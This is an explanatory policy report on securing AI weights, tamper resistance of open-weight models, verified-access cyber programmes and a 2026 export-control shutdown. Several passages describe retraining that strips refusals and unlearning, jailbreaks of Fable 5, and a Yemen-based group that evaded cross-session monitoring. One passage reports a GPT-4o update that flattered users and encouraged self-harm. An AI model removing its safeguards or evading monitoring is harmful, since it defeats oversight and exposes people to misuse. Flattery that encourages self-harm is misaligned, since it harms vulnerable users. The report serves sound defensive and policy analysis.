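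RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends its approach to cover research ideas, identifying 44 ways to steal the techniques that make models better. A developer can encrypt weights, but a researcher can still give away some of these techniques in a short conversation. A rival who learns enough of them may be able to train a similar model without stealing any weights.

Anthropic introduced a stricter set of protections, its ASL-3 standard, in May 2025. The company described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its policy at the time excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the standard's scope. Anthropic also conceded that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

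One of these controls is two-party authorisation, which requires an employee to get a second person's approval before accessing the weights. A thief with one stolen account should not be able to get them, but the control gives much less protection if the same trick would fool both people.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which makes theft slow because the weights are so large. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest current models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second, a thief could copy the whole file in 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit (10⁶ bits) a second, copying it would take 8 million seconds, or 93 days, and the thief would have to go unnoticed the whole time.

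A limited connection can still carry ordinary answers. At 1 megabit a second, it carries about 20,000 English words a second, though a large service would need more, and video far more. The limit has to apply to all connections combined, because a thief using 100 connections of 1 megabit a second each could remove the terabyte in 22 hours. Compressing each weight to half a byte, which usually makes the model only slightly worse, would halve the time. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so ordinary physical security is needed too.

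### Authorised users and escaped copies

A developer could use remote attestation and a location check to control which computers run a model and where those computers are. But the key server does not check what customers ask, and the encryption protects harmful questions as well as harmless ones.

A developer can partly fix this by building a content filter into the approved software. Removing the filter would change the fingerprint, so the key server would withhold the key. A guarantee processor could enforce a filter too, but this method uses hardware that already exists.

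Such a filter might be backed by less monitoring than one on the provider's own servers. A provider that reads its own logs can notice a user trying fifty versions of a forbidden question and close the account. In NVIDIA's design for customers' premises, the developer does not see the questions or answers, and the customer controls what the system may record. The customer therefore has to watch for misuse, and may be the one responsible for it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* presents the same secrecy as an advantage, because a subpoena cannot make the provider hand over questions it cannot read. Customers with medical or legal records have good reasons to want that secrecy, but it also makes misuse harder to investigate.

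Withdrawing permission also may not stop a model immediately. A developer can refuse to release the key the next time a customer's machine starts, but a machine that is already running has the weights in memory. Unless the approved software regularly requests new permission, that machine can keep running the model until somebody switches it off.

None of these measures helps once a readable copy has escaped. The thief no longer needs the key, so changing it achieves nothing, and every further copy works as well as the original. Recovering a stolen disk would not undo the theft, as recovering a stolen bomb might, because the developer could never know how many other copies existed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) discusses models that could run only on particular hardware even after a leak, but gives the idea its lowest readiness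 rating, which is for technologies that lack even working prototypes.

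## Licences and tamper resistance for openly released weights

Encryption lets a developer keep readable weights from people it does not trust, but a developer that publishes its weights gives everyone a readable copy. It can still attach licence conditions to the download or try to build a barrier into the weights themselves. The conditions do little to restrain anyone who ignores them. Enough retraining can undo any built-in barrier known so far, though some take far more work to undo than others.

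### A licence that its publisher cannot police

Some publishers release weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, such as military or illegal ones. Users accept the terms and download the file, but nothing in the file checks how they use it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, give the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited this. They conclude that governments should worry more about who can get the weights than about the legal terms attached to them.

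Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that the publisher of an open-weight model generally cannot monitor or stop a forbidden use, because other people run the model on their own computers. The publisher also cannot recall a flawed model. In April 2025, after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would keep working.

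Users also modify models and pass them on, often across borders, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for any harm. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models are versions retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, struggles to find and remove those that break its rules.

A publisher can train a model to show a distinctive behaviour, called a watermark, that identifies copies of it. This could help prove that a company's product contains the model in breach of the licence. It is much less useful against somebody who runs the model privately, since the publisher never examines that copy. A licence is therefore easiest to enforce against businesses that sell openly and a court can reach.

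### Refusals and removed knowledge

The simplest barrier inside the weights is a trained refusal. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well refusals survive when someone alters the model. Its main experiment covered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and tampering method, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because a badly damaged model can give answers that look dangerous but are useless.

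Researchers scored 21 models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against attack.

A model that refuses a request still has the dangerous knowledge. Developers use unlearning to try to remove that knowledge after the main training. One common method trains the model further so that text on the forbidden subject produces random-looking internal signals, while signals for other subjects stay the same. A related method, circuit breaking, redirects the signals away from their original pattern. Both can make a model seem ignorant, but a little retraining usually brings the knowledge back, which suggests that most of it was still in the weights.

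Retraining can remove a safeguard even when the training text is unrelated to the forbidden subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they retrained a model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

Another approach is to simulate an attack during training. The developer simulates someone retraining the model for harmful purposes, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack makes less progress. One such method, TAR, was among the five defences that failed in TamperBench. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their own comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate, and because earlier testers had found that it damaged the model's fluency and still resisted retraining poorly.

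Developers often report that these defences withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that in tests by outsiders, even the best defences lasted only several hundred steps (updates of the weights). One likely reason is that developers train against a narrow range of attacks, while a real attacker can choose one outside that range.

### Leaving the knowledge out

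If developers filter unwanted knowledge out of the training data, they don't have to remove it from the model later. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They tried to keep the models from learning biology related to weapons, and tested for this knowledge with questions that were not themselves dangerous. A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document, about 8–9% of the total. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless flagged documents in the last part of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model.

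The filtered models did much worse on the biology questions and no worse on unrelated tests. They withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much retraining as models protected only after training could withstand.

This is a real improvement, but 305 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the text used in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to retrain a model. For some attackers, getting the text and expertise may be harder than paying for the computing.

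Filtering also failed when the question came with a summary of a relevant scientific paper, which gave the filtered models the information they needed to answer. Circuit breaking prevented this until retraining removed the circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people can search for such papers themselves, so a model that needs to look everything up may add little to what they could already do.

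Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that the advantage measured for these models may come from how their weights are arranged rather than from the missing knowledge. Their runs lasted only 293 updates, so they do not show how the models would compare over 10,000. But they give good reason not to assume that a model that resists one form of retraining will resist others.

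A finer filter hides individual words and leaves the rest of the document in the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered text needed 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the filtered model. For a filter that removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. Word-level filtering was also ten times more resistant to retraining than a leading unlearning method, and it caused no noticeable loss on tests of other subjects.

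Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and used some of the discarded documents to train the model in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on medical documents that made the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. These are their results for models of about 1 billion parameters, with errors measured before retraining and compared with the unfiltered model:

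| Method | Medical text needed to undo it (million tokens) | Added error on medical questions | Added error on biology questions | Added error on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Filtering words | 0.23 | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.15 | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| Suppression during training | 2.09 | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

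Unlearning did the most damage to the model's medical knowledge before retraining, but it took only slightly more text to undo than ordinary filtering. Suppression took about 20 times as much text to undo as document filtering, and its advantage grew with the size of the model. A developer who tested the models only in their released form would therefore have wrongly picked unlearning.

Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the text used in the original training. After further retraining, the suppressed model answered medical questions about as well as the model with word-level filtering.

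A claim that a method resists a certain number of tokens means little by itself. Document filtering withstood 305 million tokens in one of the two sets of experiments, but only 0.10 million were needed to undo it in the other. The experiments used different models, subjects and definitions of success, so these numbers are useful only for comparing methods within the same experiment.

Specialised biological models may be easier to tamper with than chatbots because they are smaller. Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters after removing viral proteins from the training data. This filtering made the models worse at filling in hidden parts of viral proteins, and made the larger ones worse at predicting how mutations affect those proteins, but it hardly changed performance on other proteins.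 Retraining on the removed proteins restored both abilities. In the largest model, recovering the ability to fill in hidden parts took 12–20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47–79. Recovering the ability to predict the effects of mutations took about a third as much computing.

Recovery took more computing as the models grew. A 20-fold increase in size, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, raised the computing needed to recover the more demanding ability roughly 30- to 80-fold. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but even a further thousandfold increase would bring the cost to only about $80,000, which a state could easily afford.

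Filters work best on whole fields of knowledge. According to Casper and colleagues, they have been less successful with narrow scientific topics and with general conduct such as toxic language. It is also unclear whether a filter could remove the knowledge needed to attack computers but keep the knowledge needed to defend them. A model that has never learned virology can't help even a well-credentialed vaccine researcher.

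### Passwords inside the weights

A password-locked model is meant to keep a skill available to users who know a secret password while hiding it from everyone else. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes one kind, in which the developer trains the model to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains the password. The skill is still in the weights, so this lock has the same basic weakness as a trained refusal.

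Another kind of lock uses the correct values of some of the weights as the key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a scheme in which the developer picks a small set of weights that strongly affect the model and changes them until the model is useless. An authorised user receives the correct values and puts them back. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* proposes releasing a single file with several levels of ability, each unlocked by its own key.

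Unlike a permissive action link, these locks cannot limit the number of wrong attempts, because an attacker who has downloaded the model can keep trying on new copies. He can also try to repair the altered weights by retraining them. If an authorised user makes the key public, anyone can use it to unlock every copy with the same lock, and the model's publisher cannot change the lock on files that people have already downloaded.

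A developer could avoid this by removing the sensitive part of the model before release. Maiwald and colleagues mention training methods that make this possible by concentrating dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model. The developer could keep the complete version on its own servers for trusted users. Outsiders could still try to teach the public version what it lacks, but they could not unlock the missing knowledge, because it would not be in the released weights.

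### How long a lock on a closed model matters

Restricting a closed model delays access to its capabilities, and the length of the delay depends mainly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. According to Özcan and colleagues, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. More recently, Hossain and colleagues put the gap at "only several months", and Maiwald and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that dangerous capabilities become more accessible a few months after a frontier model's release. Both mention the gap only in passing, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is probably well under a year.

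Suppose that in January a company releases a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, and restricts that skill. If an open-weight model catches up in July, defenders have had six months. That may be enough time to fix widely used software whose makers issue regular updates, but it is probably too short for a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years, or for a government that needs to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

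The delay could be longer or shorter for a particular skill, because the gap is an average across many tests. It could be longer if the open-weight publisher filtered that skill out. A leading developer could end the delay at once by publishing its own weights.

Restricting closed models can still be worthwhile after the first skill has spread. If companies lock each new model, the most recent six months of progress stay restricted, even though every skill eventually becomes available elsewhere. This helps most if the newest models are also the most dangerous, and much less if an older model is already good enough for the attack someone is planning.

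### The Open-Weight Paradox

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open-weight models may make the world less safe. People who lose legitimate access may turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips or foreign providers with weaker rules. Governments and companies would then see less of what people do with AI. Countries that cannot train their own models would also depend more on a few foreign companies.

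Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, offers several kinds of evidence that restrictions displace users, but most of it is indirect. Chip smuggling shows that some buyers evade export controls, but not how many people would switch to a more dangerous model if a safer one became unavailable. He also points to the more than two million public models on Hugging Face, but these accumulated while publishers were free to release them, so their number is weak evidence of what a restriction would do.

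He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had prohibited. This is good evidence that workplace rules without a barrier often fail. But many of those tools were presumably chatbots whose providers can monitor and block users. A restriction on open weights could leave people using these supervised services rather than move them to unsupervised ones.

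The history of encryption supports him better. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed, largely because software is easy to copy. Published weights are just as easy to copy, so a ban would do little about models already in circulation. It could do more about unpublished models, because few organisations can afford to build a leading one, whereas a few programmers can write an encryption program.

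Gomes also argues that restricting open weights misses the real problem, because customers can remove safeguards from closed models too if the provider lets them fine-tune. Closed models do have this weakness, but their providers can inspect the training examples, monitor how customers use the fine-tuned model and withdraw it.

His solution is to distribute weights widely and put the controls in the chips, using attestation and guarantee processors under international supervision. He admits that older chips would remain outside the system for years, and compares this to the gradual phase-out of leaded petrol. His own evidence suggests a bigger difficulty, because his proposed controls are for data-centre chips and he describes compressed models that already run on consumer computers. If he is right that useful models are becoming small enough for a laptop, controls on data-centre chips will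 cover less and less of their use. Any weights published before the controls exist will also stay available.

His concern about concentrated power is more persuasive. He cites figures showing that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres and that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in GPU clusters. For most other countries, downloading a model is the only way to have a capable one that no foreign company can switch off.

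Tamper resistance could make this concentration worse if it became reliable. *Position* (2026) warns that the techniques for filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data can also suppress information a government or company dislikes. Users can now retrain a censored open-weight model to restore what is missing. A barrier that stopped a terrorist from retraining a model might also stop these users, because it could not distinguish between their purposes.

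The main argument for restriction is that a developer can lift it later but can never undo a release. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose deciding how openly to release each model based on evidence of its safety. A developer could offer a model to a few testers first, then to paying customers on its own servers, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared. But outside researchers can't fully examine a model without its weights, and waiting achieves little if a competitor publishes something similar. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

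The two positions are closer than the title of Gomes's paper suggests. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, and he expects fewer users to go elsewhere if governments pair the restrictions with monitored, subsidised cloud access. Poorer countries would still depend on someone else's servers, but governments could offer this access without waiting for a new generation of chips.

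## Verified access to models with dangerous cyber skills

During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released their models with the most dangerous hacking skills in stages, starting with a few chosen customers. The weights stayed on servers run by the companies or their cloud partners, so every request came from an account and could pass through a filter. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, a company with this setup can give a skill to one customer and withhold it from another, but it first has to tell the two apart.

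### How Claude Mythos reached more people

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, saying it could find and exploit security flaws in software better than all but the most skilled humans. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic sells the model, but its claims are hard to dismiss as marketing because the maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg have since patched these two flaws.

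Anthropic kept the model off general sale. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations and predicted that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. People still had to check each flaw, report it and write a repair, and this work was now slower than finding the flaws.

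In the same announcement, Anthropic said a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that as far as it knew no developer had them yet. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model with protections that block some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might also be sent to the older model.

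Anthropic had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise. It could release Fable 5 so soon because it accepted less precise safeguards. Customers already approved for Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, until a government order in June interrupted access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the later pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as a single model with different safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. Fable, the public version, therefore seems to lose very little performance outside the blocked subjects.

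By autumn, safeguards mattered more than the choice of model. Anthropic sold Claude Opus 5.5 to the public and reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers. Yet with its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on one of Anthropic's hacking tests, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Restricting Mythos 5.1 without also putting safeguards on Opus 5.5 would have given the public unrestricted use of the model that scored higher on that test.

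On 6 October Anthropic expanded its verification scheme so that it loosens the safeguards on the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models together for verified users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. The higher tiers are for penetration testers and red teams, who look for weaknesses in systems by attacking them with the owner's permission.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
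|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

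Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the highest tier. Anthropic accepts individuals into the lowest tier if they have a paid account, a government photo ID and a description of their security work. Six months earlier, only about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI divided its access programme, Daybreak, into two tiers in August (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model at the time, and Daybreak Red gave access to models trained specifically for security work.

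OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits (working attacks on particular flaws). GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with every safeguard on and 2.0% without the surrounding filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests because the model's trained refusals already blocked nearly all of them. This result supports the Frontier Model Forum's recommendation to test safeguards separately as well as together. A test of the full system alone would have shown a 1.5% completion rate, but not which safeguard kept it low.

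OpenAI's approach has an advantage over Anthropic's use of one model with two sets of safeguards, because someone who gets past OpenAI's filters still faces the model's trained refusals. But OpenAI can't switch off a trained refusal for one customer, so it had to train a second model. The test was OpenAI's own, and it measured whether a model attempted a request, which is weak evidence of how well the safeguards resist a determined attacker.

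In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version would review code and help patch it, but would refuse to write even a demonstration exploit. OpenAI planned to offer more through Daybreak. The Next Web had pointed out in August that the risk framework governs how capable a model may be, not who gets access to it.

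By late November, OpenAI had made those decisions model by model, generally requiring more approval for newer and more capable models. Daybreak Blue loosened the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6 Astra it did so only if the user's organisation also had Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself, which individuals could not apply for. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model announced on 5 November, needed a further approval on top of Red.

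### Which layers are barriers and which are rules

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 GovAI review, groups current safeguards into five practices. Developers filter a model's training data, train the model further afterwards, and test it before release. The tests help them decide on what conditions to release the model and how to design the other safeguards. Once the model is in use, they monitor it and control access to it. Verified access depends mainly on these last two practices. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GovAI guide for policymakers, Clifford considers none of the available methods wholly reliable.

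Most layers of a verified-access programme rely on both software enforcement and people, but the purpose check relies on people alone.

| Layer | Technical barrier | Procedural rule or human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Software keeps the stricter filter on unapproved accounts | Reviewers decide whether the documents are convincing |
| Purpose check | None | The applicant describes the work and promises to stay within it |
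| Account tier | Software controls which models and filters an account can reach | The customer's administrator chooses which colleagues to add |
| Output classifier | It blocks answers on listed subjects | The provider writes the list |
| Monitoring across sessions | Software flags suspicious patterns | Staff decide what each flag means |
| Suspension | A closed account gets no answers | Staff decide when to close it |

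Some of the barriers are quite strict. An organisation that exceeds its 75 seats for Red Team Access through Anthropic's developer console loses the looser safeguards in all its workspaces there until it is back within the limit. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. Since September it has also required individuals in Daybreak to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful.

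The purpose check is the weakest layer. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target system has approved each test. OpenAI permits work only on systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. But a verified tester could use the model against a company that never agreed to a test, and the request might look exactly the same as an authorized one. Similarly, a permissive action link cannot verify whether an order is lawful. Anthropic also bans requests with "stated malicious intent" in every tier, but a careful attacker will hide that intent.

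Classifiers are meant to compensate by detecting signs of the user's purpose in the request. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities but not compiled programs, the form in which companies usually sell software. Anthropic presumably thinks people who have the source code are more likely to have the right to inspect it. That guess is sensible for commercial software but not for open-source software, whose code anyone can download.

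Developers can also give customers a model's results without letting them use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service that runs Mythos 5 in the background and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. This barrier depends much less on the customer's honesty, but an attacker can also use a list of flaws to learn where to look, so it still matters whose code the customer is scanning.

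### Why most alarms are false

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests (95) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (about 10,000), so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. At five minutes per flag, staff would need about 840 hours to check them all.

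Making the classifier ten times more precise would help, but about ten in eleven flags would still be false. Looking at accounts instead of single requests works better. Suppose 100,000 honest customers send about 100 requests each, and the 100 harmful requests come from five accounts, 20 from each. Staff investigate only accounts with at least three flags. If false alarms are independent, about 15 honest customers will reach three flags by chance, and all five attackers almost certainly will too. Staff then have about 20 accounts to check, a quarter of which belong to attackers.

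False alarms are not independent, though, because a security professional's ordinary work looks like an attack and sets off one alarm after another. Many of the accounts flagged as suspicious would therefore belong to honest professionals. Verified access identifies these people in advance, so the provider can expect such requests from them and watch for signs that they have gone beyond their approved work.

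Account monitoring also limits how many times an attacker can try to get past the classifier, and identity checks make it harder to get more tries by opening new accounts.

### Tying the filter to the user

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a general version of these programmes. A filter that reads only the text can't tell a virologist's question from an attacker's identical one, so wherever the provider draws the line, it refuses some honest users and helps some dishonest ones. Users can state their job or purpose, but they can also lie about it. Wybitul therefore recommends that providers use credentials that are harder to fake.

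The system would classify the model's answer by subject, then check whether the user has the credentials for that subject. Everyday answers would need none. Answers about advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis or cybersecurity would require confirmation from a recognised institution, and an outside company would check that confirmation. When the system was confident about the subject, it would stop an answer to an unverified user and explain which credential was missing. In borderline cases it would let the answer continue but keep a fuller record for later review. It would refuse clearly harmful requests whatever the user's credentials.

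Wybitul also proposes a new kind of classifier, built into the main model as a small "expert module" with a gate that switches it on. Providers usually make a separate classifier smaller than the model it checks so that it runs fast. An attacker can exploit this by using language that the larger model understands and the smaller one doesn't.

During training, only examples from a risky subject, such as advanced virology, would adjust the weights in that module, a technique called gradient routing. The same examples would train the gate to open. Later, when a question required advanced virology, the gate would open and trigger a check of the user's credentials. If the user lacked them, the system would stop the answer.

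This is appealing because, ideally, the model could not use the dangerous knowledge without triggering the check. It works only if the knowledge is confined to the module. If the rest of the model learned enough virology from ordinary biology texts, it could answer with the gate closed. The paper reports no experiments, and Wybitul acknowledges that gradient routing had shown promise only in smaller models. Cybersecurity would probably be especially hard, since defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

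The tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2026 resemble the credential system. The companies' experience suggests that "solve" in Wybitul's title is too strong. A credential is good evidence of who someone is and where they work, but weaker evidence of what they will do with an answer.

### Two failures

Anthropic carefully selected its partners for Mythos, but a little over a month after the April announcement, The Verge Today (2026) reported that at least a few unauthorised parties had got access to it.

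This was a failure of access control, since people Anthropic had not approved reached the model. The right remedy depends on the cause. A hardware key helps if someone steals a password, but not if an approved user willingly shares access. The breach came to light fairly quickly, but Anthropic could not take back any answers the intruders had already received. The intruders may also have faced few further obstacles, because Anthropic said its filters for Mythos were not yet strong enough for the public.

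In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a cell based in Yemen had used Claude to develop guidance, navigation and control software for a precision rocket, and to get help with ballistic missiles and hypersonic gliders. The National, which identifies the group as the Houthis, reports that the group eventually test-fired a guided rocket. Anthropic said there was no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon.

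Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of the requests, but the company's monitoring across sessions failed to connect the group's separate conversations in time to stop the project. The group had also built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, so closing its accounts could not take the toolkit away.

David Reis, of the AI security company Alice, told The National that people who do several mildly suspicious things are usually easier to catch than people who do only one. His company sells tools for detecting such abuse, but the arithmetic of flagged accounts supports his claim.

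Stricter checks in the Cyber Verification Program would not have stopped this group. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards and checks only customers who ask for looser ones, so someone who works around the filters on the ordinary service never has to apply.

### What defenders pay, and who chooses them

Many cyber defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to approved users, completed just 57.3% of the advanced requests in the company's test.

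Filters can become less intrusive, particularly on less dangerous models. Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. It had also avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, so a harmful request that the classifiers missed was presumably less dangerous.

Defenders who are refused access may lose a lot. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model found at least 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox. It also reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This complaint is strongest for skills that open-weight models already have. These attackers have to wait for the newest skills, but so do defenders whose applications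 are still under review.

In early December, Anthropic was taking longer than its two-week target to review Red Team applications because of high demand. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. These requirements make it harder to get access through a fake company, but they also make it harder for legitimate new firms to qualify.

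Verification and monitoring also reduce privacy. Individuals applying to Anthropic show a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. By default the company keeps requests to Mythos for 30 days, and its programme requires that people be able to review automated safety flags. These records are unusually sensitive for security work because they can describe unrepaired flaws. Anthropic lets some organisations with an existing exemption avoid retention, and plans a system that would run automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. This would reduce how much data Anthropic holds, but the customers with the most privacy would also be the hardest for it to investigate.

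Axios describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a new centre of power in cybersecurity because they help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Both companies also sell security products, so they can end up deciding whether their competitors get access. OpenAI says that buying its services does not guarantee access to Daybreak, which prevents it from simply selling approval but does not remove the conflict of interest.

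An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons the company may turn an organisation down, including doubts about its identity, a risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and customers who are mainly military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. All of these are relevant to misuse, but deciding whether a country's laws make a hospital or power company there too risky is close to a foreign-policy judgement. The US government takes part in that judgement for the highest tier, while Anthropic's staff make it for the other two.

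## The June 2026 order that shut off two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the United States government used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of the same model. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both versions for everyone. The government lifted the order 18 days later. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

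### From launch to shutdown in three days

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which invited developers to give the government early access to models with advanced cyber skills. The order stated that this scheme did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a few partners. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 beforehand, according to the think tank CEPA.

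Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Rasser recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that about 24 hours of hurried exchanges followed. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and its own employees. *From PGP to Mythos*, a short history of export controls on software, reports that by some accounts Anthropic began cutting off access within about 90 minutes.

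On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again on 1 July.

### What the Amazon researchers found

The letter justified the order only in general terms. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the letter as referring to emerging technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". That evening, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards.

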